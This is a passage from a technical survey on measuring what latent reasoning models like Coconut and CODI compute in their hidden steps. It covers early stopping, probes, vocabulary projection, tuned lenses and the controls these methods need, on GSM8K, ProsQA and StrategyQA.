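|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8K | 98.1 / 99.3 | 54.4 / 69.0 | 44.2 / 53.6 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 92.0 / 97.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 4.0 |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 45.5 / 47.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 89.3 / 90.6 | 19.5 / 22.5 | 30.9 / 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA | 71.1 / 74.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PrOntoQA | 54.6 / 54.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.7 |

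On the two logic data sets, the latent models almost always give their final answer at k = 0 and keep it. The written-reasoning models need 47% to 98% of their steps before their answers settle.

Random guessing can't explain the latent models' stability. ProsQA offers two options, so a model that guessed at every early stop would first match its final answer after about one step on average, or 16% of the budget. Its stable match would come after about five steps, or 84%, because every later guess would also have to match the final answer. The latent models' highest stable match on ProsQA is 4.0% of the budget, from CODI on GPT-2.

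Dilgren and Wiegreffe also measured the probability of the final answer after each number of latent steps. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, it averaged close to 1 throughout, and the scores of the competing answers stayed fairly stable. On GSM8K, the probability of the final answer rose as the model took more steps.

A model that needs no latent steps may not have solved the search while reading the question. Jin and colleagues edited the network in 405 ProsQA questions so that the other category became the correct answer, and confirmed each change with a search program. When a GPT-2 model had answered the original question correctly, it switched to the new correct answer 72.5% of the time with written reasoning, 16.6% with Coconut and 3.8% with CODI. The models stayed accurate when an edit left the answer unchanged, so altered text alone didn't confuse them. They may instead rely on features of the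 question that usually indicate the right category and that the edits leave in place. This would let them score well on the test set with no latent steps, without following the path that determines the answer.

On GSM8K, the latent models do need some of their steps. Coconut on GPT-2 has an average stable match of 69.0%, or about 4.1 of its six steps, while on Llama it needs only about 1.4. CODI needs about 3.2 steps on GPT-2 and 2.3 on Llama. The number varies widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 1.9 steps for Coconut on GPT-2, so the average would be a poor guide to where to stop on any particular question.

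A model with a low stable match isn't necessarily efficient, because its answer can settle early and still be wrong. Coconut on Llama settles soonest on arithmetic but scores only 35.7%. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced its latent states with the average state at each position, its score fell by 5.8 points, to about the same level as a Llama model they had trained to answer directly (30.1%). The other three latent models lost 25.0 to 31.5 points. Coconut on Llama probably settles early because it benefits little from its latent steps.

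The comparison with written reasoning on GSM8K also needs care. The last equation in a written solution normally states the answer, so removing it forces the model to calculate a result it would otherwise copy. In Walt's problem, a written chain without "41 − 28 = 13" no longer contains 13. A latent model appears to do that last subtraction after the end marker anyway, so stopping it early doesn't remove the same work. Written solutions also have between one and eight steps, depending on the problem, while the latent budget is always six. A one-equation problem leaves most of that budget unused, so latent models may seem to need few of their steps partly because easy questions don't require six.

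### When a short budget is unfamiliar

If a model trained with six latent steps fails when stopped after three, it may lack the results the last three would have computed. Or it may have all the information it needs but fail because the end marker is in a position where it never appeared during training.

This problem affects only wrong answers. If the model answers correctly after three steps, even in an unfamiliar format, then three are enough for that question, unless the answer was luck. A wrong answer could mean that the model needed more steps or that the format caused the error. Early stopping therefore tends to overestimate how many steps a task requires, so the finding that ProsQA needs almost none is much firmer than the finding that GSM8K needs about four.

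CODI always trains with six latent steps, so stopping earlier puts the model in a situation it was not trained on. Coconut varies the number of latent steps during training. In its GPT-2 recipe for GSM8K, written steps normally follow when there are two or four latent steps, and the answer comes immediately only on short problems with no written steps left. The recipe never uses one, three or five latent steps. On ProsQA, the recipe adds one latent step at a time, so training covers every number from zero to six, though again mostly with written reasoning afterwards.

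Published results at k = 0 show how much this might matter. Hao and colleagues trained a version of Coconut through the same stages of removing written reasoning, but never gave it any latent steps. Aswal and colleagues instead removed the latent steps from a model that had already been trained.

| GPT-2 model | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, six steps (Hao and colleagues) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
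| Trained in the same stages with no latent steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut, six steps (Aswal and colleagues) | 35.7% | 98.0% |
| The same weights, stopped at k = 0 | 7.7% | 97.8% |

On arithmetic, stopping a finished model before its first latent step lowers its score by 28.0 points, but training a model to use no latent steps lowers the score by only 12.5. The 15.5-point difference suggests that more than half of the larger drop occurs because the finished model never learned to answer without latent steps, rather than because GPT-2 can't. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons come from separate training runs. On ProsQA, both methods indicate that the steps contribute very little.

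An evaluator can make the same comparison at every budget by training a separate model for each k and comparing its accuracy, B(k), with A(k), the accuracy of the six-step model stopped after k steps. If A(3) is far below A(6) but B(3) is about the same as B(6), three steps are enough for the task, and the six-step model has learned to spread its work over six. If B(3) is also low, three steps are probably too few for this kind of model and training.

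Published studies cover parts of the B(k) curve. Hao and colleagues increased the number of latent steps per written step from zero to one to two, and GSM8K accuracy rose each time. Shen and colleagues trained CODI and Coconut models with different budgets, and both methods were most accurate with six steps. They suggest that fewer steps can't represent the whole calculation, while more steps make training harder and don't help because most problems are short.

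A later test with Coconut found a plateau beyond six steps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) retrained it on grade-school arithmetic with larger budgets:

| Latent steps in training and testing | Accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.65% | 3.14× |
| 9 | 33.48% | 2.53× |
| 12 | 31.29% | 2.08× |
| 15 | 32.35% | 1.77× |
| 21 | 32.65% | 1.38× |

The accuracies differ by at most 2.2 points. On a test set the size of GSM8K's, the 95% interval around each would extend about 2.5 points either way, so there is no sign that extra steps help or harm. Going from 6 to 21 steps removes more than half of the speed advantage.

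Retraining a model with three steps doesn't show what a six-step model has worked out by its third step, because the retrained model may solve problems in a different way. Training runs also vary, so a fair comparison would need several for each budget. Anyone claiming that "three steps are enough" should specify whether they mean A(3), which describes one trained model, or B(3), which describes what a training method can achieve with three steps.

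A model that chooses when to stop gets more practice with different lengths. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) studies one that reasons in discrete latent tokens and ends the latent phase itself, after 5.4 steps on average. It scored 63.2% across the test sets. Limiting it to four steps lowered the score by 12.4 points, and limiting it to ten lowered it by 2.7. The paper concludes that arithmetic needs more than four latent steps to build up its intermediate quantities. This is plausible, and because the model trained on varied lengths, the drop is less likely to come from unfamiliarity with short budgets. But the limit interrupts only the questions where the model would have continued, and it may never have learned to answer those from an unfinished chain.

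The number of steps a model needs can also change during training. Jin and colleagues found that as Coconut's budget of latent steps grew on ProsQA, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of those correct answers that followed an edit to the network in the question fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The model lost most of its responsiveness to the path before it reached its full budget. Early stopping on the final model would show that it needs no latent steps, but not that an earlier version had followed the path much more often.

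### Why later steps can matter once the answer is readable

Li and colleagues distinguish between an answer's *availability* and its *stability*, and early answers can be used to measure the difference. The gap between the first match and the stable match is how long the answer is available but not yet stable. During this gap, the model has already produced its eventual answer once, but at least one more step changes the early answer. For Coconut on GPT-2 with GSM8K questions, the gap averages 14.6% of the budget, or nearly one latent step. It is about half a step for CODI on the same base model and smaller still for both methods on Llama.

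Later steps can also strengthen an answer without changing it. Suppose the model gives 13 a probability of 0.45 after two steps and 0.90 after six, while 28 falls from 0.40 to 0.05. First and stable match could both be 2, even though the last four steps widened the gap between the two answers from 0.05 to 0.85. The rising probabilities that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured on GSM8K are consistent with this, but an average over all questions can't show how often it happens after the answer has settled. Plotting the probability only for questions that had already reached their stable match would show this.

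Examples from another kind of latent model show an answer strengthening in this way. The model in *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) repeatedly refines its hidden state before producing each token, and the paper decodes that state after each repetition. In the correct examples, the right digit entered the top candidates at the middle steps, then rose to first place and stayed there. In the incorrect examples, its rank fluctuated and it never stayed in first place. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

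Later computation doesn't always help. The failures that *ThinkBrake* recovered in written reasoning were cases where the model had reached the correct answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. In a latent model, the same loss would appear as a positive S(T) − A(T). It could be missed by looking at A(k) alone, which would stay flat if later steps corrected as many answers as they made wrong.

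The full run may also rely on a late state such as h_5 even when two steps are enough for the correct answer. To test this, an evaluator can select questions with a stable match of 2 or less and overwrite h_5 in the full run with h_5 from another question. If the answer often changes to the one the borrowed state should produce, the model reads its answer from late states even when early ones are enough.

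## Four ways to read an answer out of a latent state

Early stopping extracts an answer by making the model write one. An evaluator can also score a fixed answer, translate the state into words, or train a classifier on it, and these methods can give different results for the same state.

If CODI's run on Walt's question is stopped after latent position 2, vocabulary projection gives 28. If the model writes its own answer instead, it may well give 13, because it can still subtract 28 from 41 after the end marker. A classifier gives whichever kind of label the evaluator trained it to predict.

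| Readout | What it draws on | Further passes through the model | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | The question and all latent states so far | Yes | No |
| Teacher-forced score | The question and all latent states so far | Yes | No |
| Vocabulary projection | One state | No | No (yes for a tuned lens) |
| Linear probe | One state | No | Yes |

### Letting the model answer

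In early stopping after k latent steps, the model picks the most probable token at each position that follows the end marker and the opening words, together written e:

a_j = argmax_v p(v | x, h_1, …, h_k, e, a_1, …, a_{j−1})

This shows what the model would do, but it doesn't read h_k on its own. The model processes e through all its layers, so the answer may include computation that the latent steps had not done. This readout also returns only the most likely answer. If 28 has a probability of 0.41 and 13 has 0.39, it returns 28 without showing that 13 was close.

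The amount of extra work depends on the answer format. In the runs that Dilgren and Wiegreffe show, Coconut's answer follows the end marker and a "###" separator, while CODI's follows the end marker and the four tokens of "The answer is:". This gives Coconut two positions after the latent phase to finish a calculation and CODI five, which could partly explain a difference between their early-stopping curves. Using one format for both models wouldn't solve the problem, because one of them would have to answer in a format it never learned.

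### Scoring a fixed answer

With teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies a complete answer and adds up how probable the model found each of its tokens:

s(a) = Σ_j ln p(a_j | x, h_1, …, h_k, e, a_1, …, a_{j−1})

To compare two candidates, the evaluator scales their probabilities to add up to 1:

p_Yes = exp(s_Yes) / (exp(s_Yes) + exp(s_No))

Scores of −1 for Yes and −3 for No give p_Yes = 0.88. Unlike the model's own answer, p_Yes shows how strongly the model prefers one candidate to the other. Both use the same positions after the end marker, so p_Yes can include the same extra computation.

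Teacher forcing misses any answer that the evaluator did not list, and scaling can hide this. Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 0.002, No 0.001 and other words the remaining 0.997. After scaling, p_Yes is 0.67, which looks like a moderate preference for Yes, although the model was about to write something else. Reporting the unscaled probabilities as well would show the problem.

The scored text, both the answer and the words that introduce it, also has to be something the model learned to write. Li and colleagues use "###" before the answer for Coconut and "The answer is" for CODI on every data set. They describe their StrategyQA readout in terms of Yes and No, but the training example they print for that data set has the answer "true". If they scored the literal words Yes and No, they measured the probability of words that the models may never have learned to give as answers.

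Answers of different lengths are also hard to compare. Suppose one candidate is a single token with a probability of 0.30, and another has two tokens with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.95. The whole second answer has a probability of 0.19, so the first scores higher. If the evaluator averages the log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them, the second answer scores higher, with √0.19, or 0.44. Averaging favours the longer answer here because its second token is easy to predict once the evaluator has supplied the first.

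### Vocabulary projection and the tuned lens

Vocabulary projection treats a latent state as if the model were about to pick a word from it:

p_t = softmax(W · norm(h_t))

W is the model's output matrix, and norm is its final normalisation layer. The evaluator then inspects the k most probable tokens. The model runs no further passes, so the result can't include any later computation.

The method assumes that latent states represent numbers and words in the same way as the states from which the model normally writes text. This is plausible for Coconut and CODI, whose training starts from ordinary language models and uses written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the assumption may fail for models less grounded in language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during their initial training. Even in Coconut and CODI, the states rarely project to arithmetic operators, so an evaluator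 may see 24 without being able to tell whether the model got it from 4 × 6 or 20 + 4.

With CODI, the projection uses h_t, but the next pass receives the output of the small network that transforms h_t. A number that stands out in the projection could be weaker in that output, and one that is faint in the projection could be stronger.

An accurate projection can still lead to a wrong account of how the model works. Hao and colleagues projected Coconut's latent states on ProsQA and found that the first step put most of its probability on one category and some on two others, while the next step concentrated it further. They interpreted this as a narrowing search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the most probable category was the model's final answer. Since the model also gives that answer with no latent steps, it had probably computed it before the apparent search began.

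The *tuned lens* adds a trained correction for states that represent information differently from the output layer:

p_t = softmax(W · norm(A h_t + b))

The evaluator trains the matrix A and the vector b so that the result matches the words the model goes on to predict. This can recover information that plain projection misses, but the lens can also learn which words usually occur. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose states have 2,048 entries, A alone contains about 4.2 million numbers.

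Informal experiments with tuned lenses on the CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B from *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywiński et al., 2025) suggest that a lens can produce words that the latent state doesn't contain. With most lenses, "Therefore" appeared among the top tokens only after latent position 3 and became more common up to position 6, as if the model were moving towards a conclusion. But lenses trained on position 5 alone, or on positions 1 and 5, also produced the word at positions 1 and 3. They had probably learned to produce it because it is common at position 5, and then did so for states that don't contain it. Lenses trained on CODI's latent states also failed on activations from outside CODI.

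A more stable result was that the lenses detected answer numbers most often at positions 2 and 4, for any number of top tokens inspected from one to ten. This fits a pattern Cywiński and colleagues found in three-step problems, where the third and fifth latent states hold the first two intermediate results. The two numberings agree if the state at the begin marker counts as the first. The lens results are exploratory and come from a single model, so they are better treated as suggestions for a controlled test than as findings.

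### A trained linear probe

A linear probe learns one weight vector w_c and one constant b_c for each possible label c:

p(c | h_t) = softmax_c(w_c · h_t + b_c)

A probe can find information that doesn't correspond to any word, and it can treat a number such as 1,440 as one label even if it spans several tokens. It can also learn part of the task itself, which takes separate controls to detect.

The choice of label determines what a successful probe shows. A probe can be trained to predict either the correct answer or the model's final answer, and these differ on questions the model gets wrong. Liang and Pan trained probes on CODI's states as well as projecting them, and their arithmetic chains have known intermediate results that can also serve as labels.

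In the informal CODI experiments, a probe that learned to distinguish final answers from intermediate results responded most strongly at positions 3 and 5, whereas the tuned lenses detected answer numbers at positions 2 and 4. The two readouts may have picked up different things, since a state can signal that an answer is coming without containing a readable number. The probe's training data also had about four intermediate results for every final answer, so always choosing "intermediate" would have been right about 80% of the time.

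### Numbers in several tokens, and how many top words to inspect

Vocabulary projection shows single tokens, but many numbers need more than one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe let the first non-zero integer token stand for the whole number, so "5" represents 0.5. This keeps decimals in the analysis but means 0.5 can't be told apart from 5.

One of their examples shows how hard such cases are to judge. Grayson drinks three cans of soda and five bottles of water a week, and gets two cents for each can and three for each bottle. He earns 6 + 15 = 21 cents a week, or 84 cents in four weeks. Coconut answers 84, but its top tokens include 210 and 2100 and not 21. The model may have stored 21 in a form that the projection garbles, or it may have calculated (6 + 15) × 4 without ever storing the subtotal.

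The result also depends on k, the number of top tokens inspected. Dilgren and Wiegreffe use ten. In three of their four arithmetic models, the top ten tokens cover at least 90% of the probability on the median question. In the fourth, CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, it takes about 5,000 tokens to cover that much, but they kept k at ten for consistency. Their search therefore covers only a small part of that model's distribution, which could make the model look less interpretable than it is. Raising k to 5,000 wouldn't help, because a list that long would include a large share of all small numbers by chance. An evaluator can report results for several values of k to avoid relying on one arbitrary choice.

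### Support for Yes and No on StrategyQA

The clearest disagreement between readouts comes from Li and colleagues. They wanted to know whether a latent reasoning model keeps several possible answers open or settles on one early. They chose StrategyQA because its questions have only two answers, ran each question several times with randomness in decoding, and kept the questions on which some runs ended in Yes and others in No. At each latent step, they measured how much support both answers had at once, which they call the superposition score:

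SS(t) = min(p_Yes(t), p_No(t))

The score is 0.5 when the two answers are equally probable and falls towards 0 as one becomes more probable than the other. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.1.

With teacher forcing, the scores were low and nearly constant across the steps, which suggests that the model favours one answer almost from the start. With a probe, the scores were much higher and dropped clearly only at the last step. The probe also gave higher scores for CODI than for Coconut. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's output leans towards one answer early, while its latent states keep the alternative available until late.

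This conclusion depends on what the probe is, and the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the probe puts h_t into a handwritten prompt and reads the model's next-token probabilities. According to the appendix, it is a logistic regression, trained separately for each step, that predicts from h_t whether the run will end in Yes or No.

If the probe is a handwritten prompt, both readouts use the model's own output layer, and the gap shows that two ways of prompting the model give different probabilities. The handwritten prompt may be less familiar to the model, and an unfamiliar format could make the probabilities of Yes and No similar for reasons unrelated to the question.

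If the probe is a trained classifier, a state with no trace of either answer could get the maximum score for holding both. Li and colleagues balanced the training data when one answer was more common, so a well-calibrated classifier would give each answer a probability of 0.5 when the state contained no information about how the run would end. The drop in score at the last step would then mean that only the last state predicts the outcome well, which is a weaker claim than that two answers compete until then.

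Random sampling also creates a problem for the classifier. Coconut and CODI pick no tokens during the latent phase, so ordinary sampling doesn't change their latent states. The paper's equations allow for noise at each step, but the only sources of randomness it lists are standard decoding settings such as temperature. If there were no others, all runs of a question would have the same latent states and differ only in the answer sampled at the end. The classifier would receive identical vectors labelled Yes in some runs and No in others. At best, it could predict each question's share of Yes answers. That would keep SS(t) above zero even if nothing in the latent phase resembled competition.

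The sampled answers would also help check the teacher-forced scores. If the model answers No to a question in 30% of runs at temperature 1, and the latent states are the same in every run, its probability of No after the last step must be about 0.3. A teacher-forced score far below that would indicate that the scored text doesn't match what the model writes. The low scores could also be accurate, if most of the selected questions had only a few runs with the less common answer.

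The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of readout can reverse the conclusion, but weak evidence that latent states hold two answers at once. Publishing the probe's accuracy at each step would help. If a trained probe can't predict the final answer until the last step, its earlier scores reflect missing information. A prompt-based probe would need a different check, such as the unscaled probabilities of Yes and No.

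### Searching the states for a complete solution

Most earlier work judged vocabulary projections by looking at a few examples. Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the search on GSM8K, using reference solutions written as equations. Their *backtracking search* works from the answer to the question:

1. Check that the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always true when the model answers correctly.
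2. Take the last equation of the reference solution and look for its operands (the numbers it combines) among the top ten tokens at earlier latent positions.
3. If an operand is the result of an earlier equation, look for that equation's operands at positions before it.
4. Count the solution as found if the search locates every number it needs.

Many problems have several valid solutions, so the search accepts any of up to ten for each question. In a more lenient version, numbers in the question count as available operands, so the latent states don't have to contain them.

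| Questions | Found in latent states alone | Found when question numbers may serve as operands |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly, Coconut on GPT-2 | 65% | 93% |
| Answered correctly, other three models | 8% to 17% | 65% to 71% |
| Answered wrongly, all four models | not reported here | 24% to 36% |
| Best of five random solutions | not reported here | 2% to 8% |

The random solutions come from other problems with the same number of steps. They show that the top ten tokens don't match just any solution, so the high rates for correct answers are not simply a result of long word lists.

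The lenient rule makes the search much easier, though. In another test problem, Bailey gets a $5 weekly allowance for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the task is to find how much she had at first. The solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Once 5, 8 and 100 count as available, the search only has to find 40. For the three models whose rate falls below 20% without this rule, the result mainly shows that intermediate results appear in the latent states, and doesn't show that the states contain whole equations.

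The random baseline may also be too easy to beat. A random solution ends in another problem's answer, and the search stops immediately if that number isn't among the top ten at the answer position. Many random solutions may therefore fail before the search examines any latent states. A stricter baseline would keep the correct final answer and replace only the intermediate results.

The same first check affects the comparison between right and wrong answers, because all correct predictions pass it but only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong ones do. The search therefore finds a valid solution for somewhere between 43% (24/56) and 77% (36/46.5) of the wrong predictions that pass. The gap in the table between right and wrong answers thus partly reflects what appears at the answer position, after the model has finished its latent steps.

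Bailey's problem also shows that a model can encode a solution without using it. Coconut answered 140, apparently by adding the 40 instead of subtracting it. The search still found the correct solution, because the correct answer, 60, ranked sixth at the answer position and 40 was the top token at an earlier step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that in such cases the states encode an incorrect solution more strongly.

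The search also succeeds less often on longer solutions. With question numbers allowed, the success rate for Coconut on GPT-2 falls from 99% on two-step solutions to 38% on five-step ones, and for CODI on GPT-2 from 85% to 20%. The models may handle long calculations less reliably, but the search also has to find more numbers in longer solutions. Some searches fail because the model takes a valid shortcut that skips a number in the reference solution. In a problem about three people's crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 before adding 46, while Coconut seems to add all three at once and never stores 76.

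### Changing the numbers in the question

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed *forward chaining*, which doesn't need the reference solution that backtracking requires. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each latent position as a result, lists the equations that could produce it, and edits the question to change one operand at a time, checking whether the result changes as the equation predicts.

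In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number of medals given out is 10 times what they have together. One of CODI's latent states projects to 17. Two equations could explain this, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. The edits to the question separate them:

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | The state projects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
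| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe test each equation with its own three edits. The right equation passes all three, but the wrong one also passes one, so a rule that required only one success would accept both.

They applied the method to 460 GSM8K questions, about a third of the test set, in which every number is a single token and no number occurs twice. On the questions that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, they verified a complete solution 93% of the time when each equation had to pass at least one of three edits, 84% when it had to pass at least two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most informative, but it may be too low because an edit can also fail when the model miscalculates or solves the changed problem in a different way. On questions the model answered incorrectly, the rate was up to 62 percentage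 points lower.

CODI's rates differed by at most 8 points between GPT-2 and Llama, but Coconut's were up to 49 points lower on Llama. This matches the evidence from early stopping that Coconut on Llama benefits little from its latent steps on arithmetic.

Editing the question gives stronger evidence than finding a matching number, because it shows that the state follows the calculation when the inputs change. But it doesn't show that the state affects the final answer, which might change because the model reads the new numbers directly from the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they do not claim that the model causally uses the solutions they find, and they call the evidence from backtracking correlational. To test whether the state affects the answer, an evaluator could keep Ali's original question, overwrite the state for 17 with the one for 18, and check whether the answer changes from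 390 to 400. Cywiński and colleagues report using activation patching on CODI to confirm that the model needs its stored intermediate results, so there is some causal evidence for that method on arithmetic.

### Probes and forced answers in written reasoning

Readouts can disagree not only in small latent models but also in large models that reason in words. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three readouts in two such large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At points along each written chain, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer from its hidden states, forced the model to answer immediately, and asked another language model to infer the final answer from the text so far. They scored each readout by its agreement with the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

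On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, long before the text reader could. On the much harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised this with a measure comparing how fast each readout's accuracy rose with how fast the text reader's did. A value near 0 means the two rose together.

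| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The two internal readouts agree on the main pattern, which makes it more credible. They sometimes differ on individual questions, and neither is consistently better. When they disagreed early in the chains on MMLU-Redux, the forced answer was right more often for DeepSeek-R1, while the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS.

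Forced answers did worse in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the accuracy of forced answers dropped in the second half of the chain, even as the model approached its final answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that cutting the reasoning off abruptly puts these models in an unfamiliar situation. Early stopping in latent models has the same weakness, which a probe can help detect. If a probe on h_3 predicts the final answer well but the model can't give it when stopped there, the format may be the cause.

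The form of the probe made an even larger difference. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a linear probe on one token's state averaged 31.85% accuracy, barely above chance. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each position's state and classifies the weighted combination, reached 87.98% from the same layer. An evaluator with only the linear probe would have concluded that the states contain almost nothing about the answer. An evaluator could make the same error with latent steps if the information is spread over several of them, so it is useful to probe all the states up to step k as well as h_k alone.

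Linear probes can work well when they always read the same position. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained them on the last token before the written reasoning begins. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, meaning that a random example of one answer scored higher than a random example of the other more than 90% of the time. Latent steps also have fixed positions, so a separate linear probe for each step is closer to this case than to the linear probe on DeepSeek-R1, which had to work at any point in a long text.

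Cox and colleagues then moved the model's activations along the direction the probe had learned, and this flipped answers. The StrategyQA probe has not been tested this way. If moving h_t along a probe's Yes–No direction changed the model's final answer, and equally large moves in random directions did not, that would be evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads.

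## Separating what the state holds from what the readout adds

When a readout gives the right answer, that answer may not come entirely from the latent state. The question, the model's later computation and the evaluator's own classifier can each contribute. An evaluator can check for each of these, and most of the checks need no new language model.

### The decoder finishes the calculation

Early stopping tests the latent states and the decoder together. The early answer is

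a(k) = D(x, h_1, …, h_k),

where D stands for everything the model computes after the end marker. On Walt's question, for instance, D probably does CODI's last subtraction. A more capable decoder can reach the correct answer from fewer latent steps, so the first hit can change even if the states don't. If a readout that runs further passes finds answers much earlier than one that runs none, the decoder is probably doing much of the work.

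One control hides the question from the answer positions, so they can attend only to the latent states. *CALR* includes such a control, and *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar test on Monet, the vision-language model. The experimenters saved Monet's latent states for a set of images, wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same parts of those images, and supplied the states in place of the images. Accuracy was lower than when a model guessed from the text alone, but with 30 questions the margin of error is up to 18 points either way. The new questions also asked about different attributes, so a state that held only what the original question needed would have failed too.

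Both Li and colleagues and Dilgren and Wiegreffe left the question visible in their early-stopping tests, so hiding it is still only a proposal for those results on Coconut and CODI. The test would be demanding, because a model could fail it even if its latent states hold part of the answer. For example, if Walt's subtotal of 28 is in the latent states but the 41 is only in the question, hiding the question makes the last subtraction impossible. A correct answer would therefore show that the states hold the whole answer.

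A gentler control keeps the decoder and the question but replaces the latent states with average ones. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right after three steps, and 22% when those three states are replaced with average ones. If the average states don't disrupt the model, 28 points depend on what the original states hold about each question, and the other 22 come from the question and decoder. Dilgren and Wiegreffe established this control for the full budget, where average states lowered accuracy by at least 25 points in three of their four arithmetic models. Repeating it at every k would provide the baseline that early-stopping curves lack.

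The evaluator can also use a weaker reader, one too simple to do the calculation itself. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, did this for written reasoning. Their reader gives each candidate answer c the score

s_c = (U h)ᵀ (V a_c),

where h is the model's hidden state, a_c is a vector that represents the candidate, and U and V are small trained matrices with four rows each. For a model whose states have 2,560 entries, the reader has only 20,480 parameters. It can match a state to a candidate, but it has little capacity for working out an answer from the numbers in a question.

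### The question may already give the answer away

A probe on a latent state can succeed because the model worked out the answer while reading the question, or because the question's wording reveals it. To check for these possibilities, the evaluator trains the same kind of probe on the last position of the question.

Suppose a linear probe predicts the final answer from h_3 with 80% accuracy. The same probe reaches 74% at the last question position, and always choosing the most common label gives 55%. The probe on h_3 beats that baseline by 25 points, but 19 of those points were available before the latent phase began. The net gain at step 3 is at most 6 points, and even this may not reflect new information. The latent steps may only have put information already present at the question position into a form that a linear probe can use.

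h_3 may also gain information about some questions and lose it about others, which the net figure would not show. A probe trained on both states together would measure how much h_3 adds. On a small test set, the 6 points may be noise. They correspond to about 14 of StrategyQA's 229 questions, and if only the h_3 probe is right on 30 questions and only the question probe is right on 16, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.05.

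In Coconut and CODI, the control probe should read the token before the begin marker, because the pass over that marker already produces the first latent state. A probe that can combine several positions is a stricter control, since a single position may miss information that the model spreads over the whole question.

Results with this control vary by task. Han and colleagues used a synthetic task with several candidate answers, on which Qwen3.5-4B was right 98.7% of the time after writing out its reasoning. At the end of the question, their reader found the final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with the 18.0% expected from guessing. But Cox and colleagues could predict most final answers before the written reasoning began. Coconut on ProsQA probably resembles the second case, since it gives nearly the same answers without latent steps.

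### The probe may find the next word instead of the answer

Han and colleagues identified another way an answer probe can mislead. Just before a model writes a word, its hidden state has to contain whatever produces that word. If that word is the final answer, a probe will find the answer there even if the model has determined nothing beyond its next word.

They separated the two by choosing positions where the next word and the final answer differ. Each position came just before the model named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. At these positions, they trained one reader to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer. They used only questions that the model answered correctly.

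| Model | Next candidate named | Expected from guessing | Final answer | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

(Guessing works better for the next candidate because the correct answer is ruled out there, which leaves one option fewer.)

The readers could easily recover the next candidate but could barely recover the final answer. Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on general-knowledge questions. The final answer was easier to read than the next candidate by about 40 points, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and readers, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Some answer probes do pass this control, so an evaluator can't assume the result.

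A latent reasoning model writes no words during its latent phase, which reduces the problem, but its last latent state is only a few positions away from the answer. In the synthetic task, the final answer was readable 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, 39.3% of the time four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Li and colleagues' StrategyQA probe clearly favoured one answer only at the last latent step, so it may have picked up preparation for the output rather than a late commitment to an answer.

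### The probe may learn the task itself

Probes can also compute the information they seem to find. With enough training examples, a flexible probe could learn to multiply 4 by 6 from a state that holds only 4 and 6, and the evaluator would conclude that the state holds 24.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's hidden states. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random label that it kept in every sentence and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. The labels mean nothing, so any success on this *control task* should come from the probe's ability to memorise. They defined *selectivity* as the difference between the two accuracies:

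selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a flexible probe scores 80% on the real task and 72% on the control, while a linear probe scores 77% and 54%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 23 points instead of 8, so it gives better evidence about the states. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in part-of-speech tagging, where linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

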